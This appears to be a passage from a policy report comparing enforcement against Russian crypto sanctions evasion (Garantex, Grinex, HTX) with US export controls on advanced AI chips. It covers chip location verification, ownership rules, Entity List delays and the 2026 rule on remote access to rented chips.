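The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment, up from 180 days in an earlier draft, to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. That deadline seems reasonable, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of methods that could be in place in about a year. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes. Companies would also have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden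 country, including when someone had tampered with it. This provision is important because a smuggled chip is more likely to stop reporting its location than to report that it is in Shenzhen.

The bill lets Commerce choose the mechanism. Commerce could require timed replies, on-site inventories or periodic statements from licence holders, and Faisal reports that either location tracking or inventory monitoring would satisfy the bill. Periodic statements would add little, because front companies already sign false statements about where their chips will go. If Commerce chooses the weaker options, the bill could pass and change almost nothing.

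The chip industry has fought the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they put nothing in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips and that the bill's text rules out kill switches. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, which would bring back the dispute over kill switches.

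In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" that smugglers were taking the company's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that it happens.

Three days before that hearing, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia had announced the software a year earlier to monitor chip performance. It now combines server data with communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 processors, fewer than Megaspeed alone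 reportedly bought.

The requirement doesn't cover every foreign buyer, and Nvidia hasn't said when it begins. A cloud company that has diverted some of its machines can also install the software on just the ones it kept. Nvidia would notice the gap only if it knew how many chips the company had bought, which it evidently didn't in Megaspeed's case. IAPS recommends a central register of chips and their owners, which would help. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act allows Commerce to keep one but doesn't require it.

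### Evidence by default and evidence that someone must switch on

A bitcoin payment happens only when it enters the ledger, so an evader can't pay without creating evidence. Nobody can delete the entry, and investigators can return to it years later with new address labels and subpoenas. In 2022 American agents seized about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, that had been stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. They had traced some of the money to accounts belonging to Ilya Lichtenstein, then found the keys to the rest in his online storage. Unlike the Bybit thieves, Lichtenstein lived in New York, within reach of a search warrant.

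Chips provide location evidence only if they have a location-reporting feature, only after someone switches it on, and only while they are connected. A suspect who has the machine can unplug it, so an update can't locate chips that have already been smuggled if their owners keep them offline.

Some evidence of where chips went already exists in records kept for other purposes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to map likely routes into China, including purchases by universities. Such records can name a buyer, which a blockchain ledger can't, but they are incomplete, and a government can stop publishing them if it dislikes what researchers find.

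Chips are easier to trace than money in one respect, because a chip keeps its identity and smugglers can't divide it. The Bybit thieves could split their haul among thousands of new addresses at almost no cost. A system that recorded every chip at the factory and checked it regularly would also give investigators owners' names from the start, which a blockchain doesn't.

### Why neither method follows a copied file

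A ledger can track a token because the computers that maintain it reject any attempt to spend the same token twice, so a token that moves is no longer at its old address. Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place and doesn't require a transaction on any shared record. The copy has no serial number of its own, and it can't respond to a timed query because it does nothing until somebody loads it onto a chip.

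Developers could alter each authorized copy slightly so they could tell whose copy had leaked. They can also train a model to give unusual answers to secret questions, which would help them recognize a stolen model behind a rival's service. These techniques might identify the source of a leak or one of its users, but they can't show how many copies exist or where they are. The developer's best chance to observe a theft is while the file is leaving its servers, which takes a little over an hour for a 500-gigabyte file at one gigabit per second.

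## Blacklist firms and deal with their successors

Once investigators know which firm is serving evaders, the government can blacklist it and forbid others to deal with it. This hurts the firm only until it can operate under another name. Since 2022 the Russian crypto exchange Garantex has gone through two American blacklistings, a police seizure and a change of name, but Russians can still turn roubles into crypto at its successors and rivals.

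### Garantex becomes Grinex

Garantex opened in 2019, registered in Estonia but doing most of its business in Moscow and St Petersburg. Estonia revoked its licence in February 2022 after finding links to criminals' wallets, and OFAC listed it on 5 April. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World's Largest Darknet Market* ties more than $100 million of Garantex's transactions to illicit actors.

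The listing did little visible damage to Garantex, so there was no collapse from which to measure a recovery. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*, Garantex processed at least $96 billion between April 2019 and March 2025. Elliptic, a blockchain analytics firm, counts more than $60 billion after the listing. If the two counts are comparable, Garantex handled about $1 billion a month in the three years before the listing and $1.7 billion a month in the three years after it. The crypto market grew in that time and Western banks cut off much of Russia, so Garantex might have grown more without the listing.

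A listing works only if other companies can recognize the listed party. Prosecutors say Garantex moved its working funds to new addresses every day so that American exchanges wouldn't recognize it. Some of them therefore did business with Garantex without realizing it.

On 6 March 2025, the US Secret Service seized three of Garantex's web domains, and German and Finnish police seized its servers, about a week after the European Union added its own sanctions. American authorities froze more than $26 million with help from Tether and charged two administrators, Aleksej Besciokov and Aleksandr Mira Serda.

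A replacement called Grinex was online four days later. It had been registered as a company in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, according to TRM Labs' *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token*. Crystal Intelligence, another analytics firm, found that somebody had set up email for the Grinex domain on 18 December and then left the site dormant until 10 March. Preparation therefore began at least 82 days before the site went online, and the four days were only the time its owners needed to switch it on.

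Grinex announced an agreement to take over Garantex's customers. It used A7A5, the rouble stablecoin, to repay their old balances, as TRM Labs' *Grinex Emerges as Likely Garantex Rebrand* describes. Garantex had begun moving funds into the token in January, before the seizure.

Trading volume took longer to return than the website did. Lex Fisun, who runs the analytics firm Global Ledger, told CoinDesk (2025) that Grinex had handled more than $40 million in its first two weeks. Garantex averaged almost $800 million over the same length of time, so Grinex started at about 5 percent of the old level. By June, the Financial Times had found that Grinex had moved billions of dollars' worth of crypto. Three months is a fair estimate of how long it took to become a large exchange again, though some of that volume may have been the same A7A5 tokens going back and forth.

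On 14 August 2025 OFAC listed Grinex and listed Garantex again, this time for its part in cybercrime, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie, *United States designates Garantex for enabling cybercriminals* (2025). Fisun had publicly linked the two exchanges in March, so Grinex operated for almost five months between its exposure and its listing.

Sanctions didn't stop Grinex, which stayed open for another eight months. It suspended operations on 16 April 2026 after a hack that cost it $13.74 million, which it blamed on Western intelligence agencies, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Chainalysis doubted that claim because the thieves didn't move the money the way state hackers usually do, according to *Crypto Platform Grinex Shuts Down After $13.7 Million Breach* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's cybersecurity agency.

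By then other firms were doing the same business. The Block's *Five crypto exchanges are helping Russia evade sanctions, filling Garantex’s void* summarizes research by Elliptic, which found that OFAC had sanctioned only one of the five. The largest of the other four, ABCeX, operates from Garantex's old premises and has processed at least $11 billion.

### What the seizure did that the listing had not

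In April 2022, OFAC listed Garantex and Hydra, a Russian darknet market that sold mostly drugs, on the same day. German police shut down Hydra's servers that day and seized $25 million in bitcoin. Hydra never reopened, although its dealers moved to rival markets. Garantex lost no servers that day and ran for three more years. The comparison is loose because a drug market and an exchange are different businesses, but it fits what happened to Garantex in 2025.

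The seizure did damage that Garantex couldn't undo by changing its name. Investigators obtained its customer and accounting databases, which they can search for years. Customers lost access to their balances and had to take a new token or wait for payment, which may have made some slower to trust the next exchange. The charges limited where the two administrators could safely travel. Indian police arrested Besciokov, who died in a Delhi jail in August 2025 while awaiting extradition. The State Department has offered $5 million for information leading to Mira Serda's arrest.

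The freeze caught less than half of the reserves that investigators have since found. Global Ledger traced more than 260 bitcoin and 3,200 ether, then worth about $34 million, that Garantex later held in reserve and used to pay customers. On the day of the seizure, one wallet collected 3,256 ether, which has no issuer that could have frozen it, and soon sent nearly all of it through a mixer.

The police also did not reach the rest of the network. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* describes research by Transparency International's exiled Russian branch. In October 2024 its researchers posed as a Hong Kong electronics exporter and contacted Exved, a payments platform linked to Garantex. Signing up took 30 minutes. An agent gave them a crypto address that had received money from a Garantex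 wallet and handled more than $112 million. The researchers also found MKAN Coin, a service run from Dubai over Telegram that swaps crypto for cash, and leaked documents connected it to a former Garantex chief executive. Neither Exved nor MKAN Coin needed the domains the Secret Service seized.

Other firms have used new names in the same way. The security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) reports in *U.K. Sanctions Cryptomus for RU Money Laundering* that the payment processor Cryptomus has changed its name several times since 2022. It became Heleket in 2025 after Canada fined it a record C$176 million. Britain sanctioned it and three other payment platforms on 8 October 2026. Heleket's support agent still denies any connection with Cryptomus.

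### When a listed party owns half

The Treasury's 50 percent rule automatically blocks any company that is at least half owned by blocked persons, so it covers some successors that OFAC hasn't named. The rule counts shares held through other companies but doesn't count control without ownership. A listed person who runs a company but holds a tenth of its shares doesn't trigger the rule, although OFAC can still list the company by name.

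Export controls had no equivalent until 2025. A legally separate subsidiary could buy controlled goods even if its parent was on the Entity List, though sellers were supposed to treat the connection as a warning sign. To cover Huawei's subsidiaries in 2019 and 2020, BIS had to list about 150 of them individually. On 30 September 2025 it published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties own at least half.

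The rule had been in force for about six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November 2025 for one year as part of a trade truce with China. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced on 9 November that it would also extend its suspension of controls on sales of dual-use goods to 16 U.S. entities by two months.

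Suppose a Chinese chip designer on the Entity List owns 60 percent of a holding company in Hong Kong. The holding company owns 30 percent of a data centre firm in Malaysia, and a second company on the Entity List owns another 25 percent of that firm. Because the chip designer owns more than half of the holding company, the holding company's whole 30 percent stake counts, instead of the 18 percent that multiplying the shares would give. With the other 25 percent, the total is 55 percent, so the Malaysian firm falls under the rule.

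Now the chip designer sells 11 percent of the holding company to a friendly investor, which cuts its own share to 49 percent. The holding company no longer counts as a listed party, so its stake in the Malaysian firm is left out of the total. That total falls from 55 percent to 25, and the firm is free to buy, even though the same people may still be running it.

The chip designer doesn't need to restructure even that much. Its purchasing manager can have a cousin register a new company with no other shareholders, and the chip designer's listed ownership is then zero under both the Treasury's rule and the Affiliates Rule. A seller that knows the cousin is buying for the chip designer still breaks the law, but the shell is meant to keep the seller from knowing. Grinex took over Garantex's customers through an agreement and a token, neither of which involves shares, and OFAC eventually had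 to list Grinex by name.

The ownership rules therefore work best against large corporate groups that hold their subsidiaries openly and don't want to break up. The Affiliates Rule adds less for the strongest AI chips, because since October 2023 BIS has required a licence to export them to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a third country. The rule matters more for weaker chips, manufacturing equipment and the thousands of other products that a listed company might want. In the example above, the rule would also cover a Malaysian firm whose Chinese owners each hold less than half.

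### The names that Commerce has held back

A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on the Entity List, and the Commerce Department publishes the names. On 16 June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported that the committee had approved adding more than 100 companies whose names Commerce had not published. They included the AI developer DeepSeek and CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips. At least 75 of the Chinese companies awaiting publication work on AI models, advanced chips or chipmaking equipment.

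Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly explain the delay but pointed to its many other enforcement tools. Kessler also signed the order extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

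There is a reasonable case for delaying blacklistings. China controls most of the supply of rare earth minerals, which American arms makers and chip factories need, and a government can bargain only with restrictions it is willing to lift. Extending concessions two months at a time also gives each side a way to respond if the other breaks the truce. And blacklisting DeepSeek alone might have little effect, since an American official has accused it of using Southeast Asian shell companies to get chips illegally.

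But delay does more harm when a company can easily change its name. DeepSeek has staff, customers and a reputation, and it will still be called DeepSeek in a year. According to one of Reuters's sources, officials had also identified dozens of little-known Chinese companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to universities. Those companies can close and reopen under other names, so a list of them goes out of date quickly, and some of the names may already be useless to an American supplier. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared the list to an arcade game in which "you've got to keep whacking the moles".

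If Washington wants to use the blacklist in negotiations, it would lose less by holding back a few famous companies and listing brokers as soon as it finds them. Beijing would find it harder to object to the broker listings, since it has been discouraging purchases of American chips. Publicity without a listing is the worst outcome for enforcement, because companies that expect to be cut off can stock up or prepare a replacement, as Garantex did.

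### Five Chinese entities and Google's trade secrets

Despite the truce, the State Department penalized five Chinese entities on 19 October 2026 under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which is aimed at foreigners who steal American trade secrets or benefit from the theft. One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a start-up founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Another was MiraclePlus, a start-up accelerator that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The other three are linked to MiraclePlus, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

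A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. The judge later threw out the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures" without naming any.

The act requires the president to choose at least five penalties from a list. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the five that apply to the MiraclePlus funds. The United States blocked their property and banned transactions with them, except imports of goods. It also limited American bank loans to them, barred them from foreign exchange dealings and bank transfers under American jurisdiction, and barred Americans from making significant investments in them. A separate licence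 gave their partners time to wind down existing business.

OFAC named the funds individually and listed each partnership's registration number. Naming them was sensible because a fund manager usually owns only a small share of the funds it runs, so the 50 percent rule would often miss them. The rule probably won't reach many of the start-ups that MiraclePlus has backed either, since seed investors normally take small stakes.

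Two differences may explain why these sanctions went ahead and the held-back listings did not. The 2022 act requires the president to impose penalties once officials have identified a significant theft, unless they are waived, whereas Commerce can leave an approved name unpublished without explanation. And the targets were a start-up and its investors, which matter far less to Beijing than DeepSeek or CXMT. The sanctions may deter future investors, but they don't recover the secrets, which had left Google years earlier.

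### What makes a successor quick

Garantex was easy to replace because a new exchange costs little to set up, its customers could move with their balances, and Russia left its managers alone. Russian authorities asked Garantex for customer records and got incomplete answers about its co-founder, but they let it operate. Besciokov lived in Russia for years after OFAC listed Garantex, and police caught him only when he was in India. OFAC had listed two earlier exchanges, Suex and Chatex, which worked from the same Moscow tower.

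Grinex probably grew within months because it was cheap to set up and customers could move to it easily, while Russian protection explains why the business has lasted for years. The evidence can't fully separate the effects of these advantages, because Garantex had all of them. Still, police permanently closed Hydra and the swap service eXch, both of which they could reach in Germany.

| | Crypto exchange | Chip broker | Large data centre |
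|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of starting again | Low: a company, a website and working funds | Low: a company, a bank account and cash for one order | Up to billions of dollars, and a large supply of power |
| Can customers follow? | Yes, within days | Yes, but the broker has to win over a supplier again | Yes, if another operator has spare chips |
| Protecting state | Russia | China for brokers based there; much less elsewhere | Depends on where the building is |

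Chip brokers resemble Garantex in most respects. Janford Realtor, the supposed estate agency in the Florida smuggling case, needed little more than a bank account and a plausible order. A broker may have only a handful of buyers and can send them the new company's name in one message. The group behind the failed $170 million order was allegedly drafting a new sales pitch within five months. An enforcer should therefore expect blacklisting a broker to work for a few months at most.

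A chip broker's weak point is its supply. Garantex's successor could find new customers for its roubles anywhere, but a chip broker has to persuade a server maker or distributor to sell to a company with no history. Sellers could therefore treat a buyer's newness as a warning sign, even if the buyer is on no list. BIS can also put individuals on the Entity List, and a person is harder to replace than a company. Listing individuals works less well against people who hide behind relatives or live in China.

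A large data centre, by contrast, is hard to rebuild. Megaspeed's hardware reportedly cost at least $4.6 billion, and rebuilding it would take the chips, the buildings and the electricity. If BIS listed an operator of that size, its customers might rent elsewhere, but the operator couldn't reappear within a week with the same capacity. It would lose access to new chips, spare parts and repairs as its machines aged. Lenders would also take the listing more seriously than a warning about a company that might not exist next year.

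The owner's easiest escape would be to leave the machines where they are and sell the business on paper to a company with clean shareholders, which neither ownership rule would catch. BIS has already used a suitable remedy against shell companies. In June 2024 it put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List because companies sending goods to Russia kept registering there, and firms that use those addresses now need a licence. A listing that named a data centre's site as well as its operator would still apply after a change of owner, and a building with its own power supply is harder to move than Garantex's customers were.

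## Close the routes through other countries and rented computers

A successor like Grinex needs a country that will let it operate, and it found one in Kyrgyzstan. Western governments can't arrest people there, so they have put pressure on the foreign exchanges and banks that serve Russian evaders, and lately on whole countries. Chinese AI developers can also use other countries without smuggling anything, by renting controlled chips in a Malaysian data centre and working on them over the internet. An American rule has restricted this since November 2026.

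### From one exchange to whole countries

When the United States sanctioned Garantex in 2022, it targeted a single exchange. In August 2025 it sanctioned much of the network around the rouble stablecoin A7A5 at once, including Old Vector, the token's Kyrgyz issuer. According to PISM, Britain also sanctioned Old Vector and Grinex, and the measures have grown broader since.

| Date | Government | Target | What it banned |
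|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | United States | A7, Old Vector and Grinex | Dealings by Americans |
| October 2025 | EU | The A7A5 token and the companies behind it | Any transaction in the token |
| April 2026 | EU | All crypto providers based in Russia or Belarus, and a Kyrgyz exchange operator | Any transaction with the providers |
| May 2026 | Britain | 18 people and companies, including the exchange HTX and a Kyrgyz bank | Dealings with their property |
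| July 2026 | EU | 14 crypto platforms outside the EU and four foreign banks | Any transaction with them |

Banning a token has an advantage over sanctioning an exchange, because A7A5 would stay off limits to Europeans even if Grinex reopened under a third name. But Russia can issue more tokens. In April 2026 the EU therefore banned another rouble stablecoin, RUBx, and the digital rouble, a state currency that Russia had not yet fully launched, according to Crypto Valley Journal, a news site.

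According to the law firm Arendt's summary, *EU adopts 21st package of restrictive measures against Russia*, the July package also lets the EU designate a country that has systematically failed to prevent sanctions evasion through crypto, and forbid Europeans to deal with any crypto provider there. Honest exchanges in that country would lose their European business because of other firms' evasion. This is harsh, but it gives local firms and regulators a reason to drive the evaders out.

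Britain's sanctions listing of HTX on 26 May 2026 was the first against one of the world's five largest crypto exchanges, according to TRM Labs' *Screening HTX Beyond the UK Designation* (2026). Britain used a power it had never before applied to a crypto exchange. Reuters' *UK targets Russian crypto networks in latest sanctions* (2026) reports that the package barred British firms from processing payments for its targets and from holding correspondent accounts, which banks keep with one another to make foreign payments. HTX was called Huobi until 2023, and Britain listed the company Huobi Global. Mayer Brown's *UK Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that Britain confirmed a week later that the sanctions covered HTX because Huobi owns it.

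HTX helped Russian platforms survive the seizure of Garantex in March 2025. TRM Labs' *UK Designates Huobi, Exmo, Bitpapa, and 11 Other Entities* (2026) calculates that HTX sent Russia-linked platforms $60 million a month before the seizure and $86 million a month afterwards. Its payments to six platforms that took over Garantex's work rose from $111 million in the 26 months before the seizure to $1.13 billion in the 14 months after it. The monthly average rose about nineteenfold, from $4.3 million to $81 million. TRM Labs reports a tenfold rise because it compares the totals without adjusting for the different lengths of the two periods. Three-quarters of the $1.13 billion went to A7.

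### What the foreign measures changed

Few published figures measure the effect of these sanctions. Global Ledger found that Grinex processed $16.54 billion in USDT and A7A5 between its launch and its closure in April 2026, including $9.25 billion while under sanctions. If the sanctioned period began with the American listing in August 2025, Grinex's average monthly volume fell by about a fifth, from about $1.4 billion to $1.15 billion. The share of its volume passing through centralized exchanges fell by nearly 35 percentage points. Large exchanges evidently refused more of its business, and Grinex found other outlets for most of it.

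A7A5's daily volume fell from a peak of $1.5 billion to about $500 million after the Western sanctions, Crypto Valley Journal reports. Measuring from a peak exaggerates the decline, and some of the lost volume may have been tokens going back and forth without paying anyone. But a fall of two-thirds is probably too large for these effects to explain fully.

HTX stayed open under the same name. Keatinge and Redlowska, writing for RUSI after a June 2026 meeting of officials and crypto specialists, reported that other large exchanges responded quickly to the British sanctions listing, some HTX users tried to withdraw their money, and payment processors reviewed their dealings with HTX. They argue that sanctions hurt an exchange where it depends on the ordinary economy, for instance on app stores, payment processors and its users' confidence.

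HTX then became harder to recognize. Exchanges pool customers' money in central wallets, and other firms identify an exchange by those wallets' addresses. *Europe sanctioned crypto exchange HTX*, an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that Global Ledger knew of 32 of HTX's central wallets before the listing and more than 750 on a single blockchain two months later. Nick Smart of Crystal Intelligence told the journalists that no other major exchange changes its wallets so aggressively. SC Media's *HTX accused of rotating wallets to evade sanctions* reports that HTX describes the changes as routine security. A British firm that wants to avoid HTX now has to recognize addresses that may be in use for only a few hours.

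PISM calls the results of crypto sanctions "moderate", which fits these figures. Pressure on foreign firms raised the cost of evasion more than listing Garantex alone had, but Russian importers could still pay.

### Paying for controlled parts with crypto

Crypto sanctions and export controls overlap when a Russian importer uses crypto to buy a part that Western companies may not sell to Russia. The United States, Britain, the EU and their partners keep a common list of 50 customs codes for goods that Russia needs for its weapons, including integrated circuits and computer-controlled machine tools. RUSI examined the trade in these goods from 2022 to the first half of 2025.

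Soon after the invasion of Ukraine, exports to Russia from a few intermediary countries jumped. By 2024 several of those countries had come under scrutiny and were selling less, while a larger and more scattered group was selling more. Hong Kong and mainland China supplied the largest share of the most sensitive electronics, and Thailand became a more important source. Machine tool sales from Kyrgyzstan, Thailand and Vietnam also rose sharply. Pressure on a few countries had moved the trade to others, much as pressure on Garantex moved its customers elsewhere.

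Paying for the goods also became harder as banks grew wary of Russian transfers, so importers turned to stablecoins and payment agents such as Exved. Some of this money supported weapons makers. RUSI notes that the United States linked crypto services from the Garantex network to payments for KB Vostok, a sanctioned Russian drone developer.

Crypto makes it easier to pay the dealer who finds the parts and the shipper who relabels them, but buyers still need both, so an enforcer can target either the payments or the shipments. RUSI recommends mapping the wallets of parts dealers and treating payments to them from unknown sources as suspicious. One dealer's wallet could lead investigators to buyers who never appear in customs records.

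Smugglers who supply AI chips to China seem to have had little need for crypto. In the Gatekeeper case, prosecutors say money came from China by wire transfer. China's large banks still have access to dollars, so a buyer there has easier ways to pay than a Russian importer does. If banks questioned unusual payments for servers more often, some buyers would probably turn to stablecoins, as Russian importers did, and pay extra fees.

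### How Washington came to regulate rented chips

Export controls restrict where chips can be sent, but a developer can rent a chip without moving it. A developer in Beijing can send its code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on thousands of chips there for two months and download the weights. The data centre may have bought every chip lawfully. Aqib Zakaria's estimate for ChinaTalk implies that Chinese companies use about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres this way, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips. Closing the rental route could therefore matter more than ending smuggling.

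Earlier American rules mostly covered sales, including sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The licence requirement for those sales had become part of a wider rule (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, 2026). In May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing that rule without saying whether the requirement still applied. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that, as a result, American firms may have sold an unknown number of chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad for over a year. On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) confirmed that the requirement applied, but let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they had.

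Commerce had already borrowed know-your-customer checks from banking. Its January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the buyer to run "rigorous" checks to keep forbidden parties from using the chips remotely.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies this kind of checking far more widely. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This was unusual. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. The Treasury's role may help explain why the rule treats data centres somewhat like banks.

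### What the November rule requires

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use it to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. As Morrison Foerster explains, these companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is the most important of these countries. Computing power counts as significant when the chips providing it have a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000.

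Suppose a Beijing developer owns a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns the Singapore company that signs the rental contract. The Singapore company counts as Chinese even if its staff and bank account are in Singapore. BIS doesn't need to list any of the three companies, so a new name makes no difference as long as the parent stays the same. The developer could still ask a friend's company to rent the chips. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so this would be illegal if the supplier knew about the arrangement, but the friend would hide it from the supplier.

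The control still applies after the chips are sold. If a Malaysian operator buys them for local customers and later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold, the change of use needs a licence, even if the operator wasn't a party to the original export. The rule also covers American chips built into a foreign-made server, although other export rules often ignore a small American share in a foreign product. The main exemption is for recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on social media and shopping sites.

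Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". BIS can't switch off the chips they already own, so it threatens to block sales of new ones. That threat matters much less to an operator that has finished buying than to one that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation.

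The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, subject to monthly reports. According to Stan, Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, new licence rules or additions to the Entity List. The EU can similarly threaten to ban all crypto services from a country, though Commerce can choose a narrower penalty.

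### How much computing the threshold allows

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 760 of them cross the 12,000,000 threshold. That is 95 eight-chip servers, worth about $24 million at the $31,000 a chip implied by the largest smuggling indictment. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so roughly 300 of them reach the threshold.

A developer could still train a capable model below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, which has the same TPP as the H100. That run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, on 759 chips. Leading models now need far more computing than V3 did, so the threshold would hold back a developer trying to compete with the best American developers.

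The rule adds together data centres that share work and data as a single system, so an operator can't split one large cluster between two buildings to keep each half under the limit. A customer might still split its rentals between unrelated operators. Renting 700 H100s from each of 15 operators would give it 10,500.

Splitting the chips across distant sites would slow training, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. A finished model is easier to spread out, since each customer's question can go to any site that has a copy. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than it restricts running models.

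Bank customers have also long split cash deposits to stay below $10,000, the amount above which American banks must report them. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is a crime, and banks report suspected cases to FinCEN, which can compare reports from different banks. To notice a customer with 15 rentals of 700 chips each, BIS would need a similar system, such as a register of every large rental that names the customer's ultimate parent.

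### Early effects and objections

Reuters reported in November 2026 on delays at two Chinese AI developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. The rule can't yet have forced an operator to cut off an existing customer, because the 90 days run until February. If the rule caused the delays, operators were most likely holding back while they worked out what it allowed. Banks often react to sanctions similarly, refusing doubtful customers before a regulator asks them to. A few weeks of delay are weak evidence of the rule's long-run effect, since an operator may resume business once its lawyers are satisfied or it has a licence.

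One objection to the rule is that BIS did not put a figure on the problem, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out, so foreign governments have little to judge the rule against. Zakaria's million H100-equivalents is an outside estimate that depends on assumptions about company spending and foreign construction. The lack of a figure weakens the case for this threshold more than the case for having a rule, because operators' licence applications will give BIS much better data. BIS could publish the totals without naming customers and adjust the threshold.

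Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also raises questions about the choice of countries, since Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore appear repeatedly in smuggling investigations but Brazil doesn't appear in the main American cases. BIS eased controls on the United Arab Emirates in 2026 by moving it into a favoured group of countries and creating a system for approving individual buyers there, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS cited a planned AI data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi and the country's commitments to protect American technology.

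Malaysia's government could reasonably conclude that the list depends on diplomacy as much as on risk. That may be useful to Washington if it leads Malaysia to offer similar commitments. But if buyers order through a sixth country, the list will soon be out of date, as lists of intermediaries for Russian parts were. The limit on serving Chinese customers is more durable because it applies everywhere. Building a data centre in another country also takes much longer than registering a trading company there, so BIS has time to notice.

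The burden falls unevenly. A Malaysian cloud company must wait for a licence to buy the same chips that an American competitor can install next door without one. BIS is short of staff, and if applications pile up, honest operators will face delays. They also have to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, which is easy when the owner is a known company but hard when it is a chain of private firms in places with secret registers.

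Operators may also feel that Washington has changed the rules retroactively. In May BIS let them keep using their chips, but in November it made what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers. BIS could ease this complaint without weakening the rule by promising not to penalize past rentals that operators disclose, and it would get better information in return. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

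### Why renting resembles banking

Customers who rent chips depend on the operator for as long as they use them, whereas a smuggler needs a seller only once. When the operator learns who a customer is, it can close the account and rent the chips to somebody else. This requires no special hardware, unlike the remote off-switch that Nvidia has refused to build into its chips. The operator can also restore an account it closed by mistake, just as Tether can unfreeze an address, so it can act on weak evidence.

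Like a bank, the operator learns about its customers by doing business with them over time. It knows who pays, where they log in from and how many chips they use. A job that uses thousands of chips for weeks suggests that somebody is training a large model, and the operator can ask who. It can notice this without reading the customer's data.

Foreign data centre operators also depend on American suppliers, much as foreign banks depend on dollar accounts. Britain and the United States have influenced banks in Kyrgyzstan and elsewhere because those banks want to keep making foreign payments. The operator of a Malaysian data centre wants more chips, repairs and software updates. The pressure is slower than in banking, because an operator can keep using its existing chips for years, while a bank cut off from dollars has trouble by the next day.

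If a developer finishes training a model and downloads the weights before the operator finds out who it is, closing the account comes too late, as it does for a bank once a payment has reached the supplier. But training takes weeks or months and a stablecoin payment takes seconds, so an operator has a far better chance of stopping the training partway. Developers also need chips afterwards to run the model for their customers, which gives operators another chance to refuse service.

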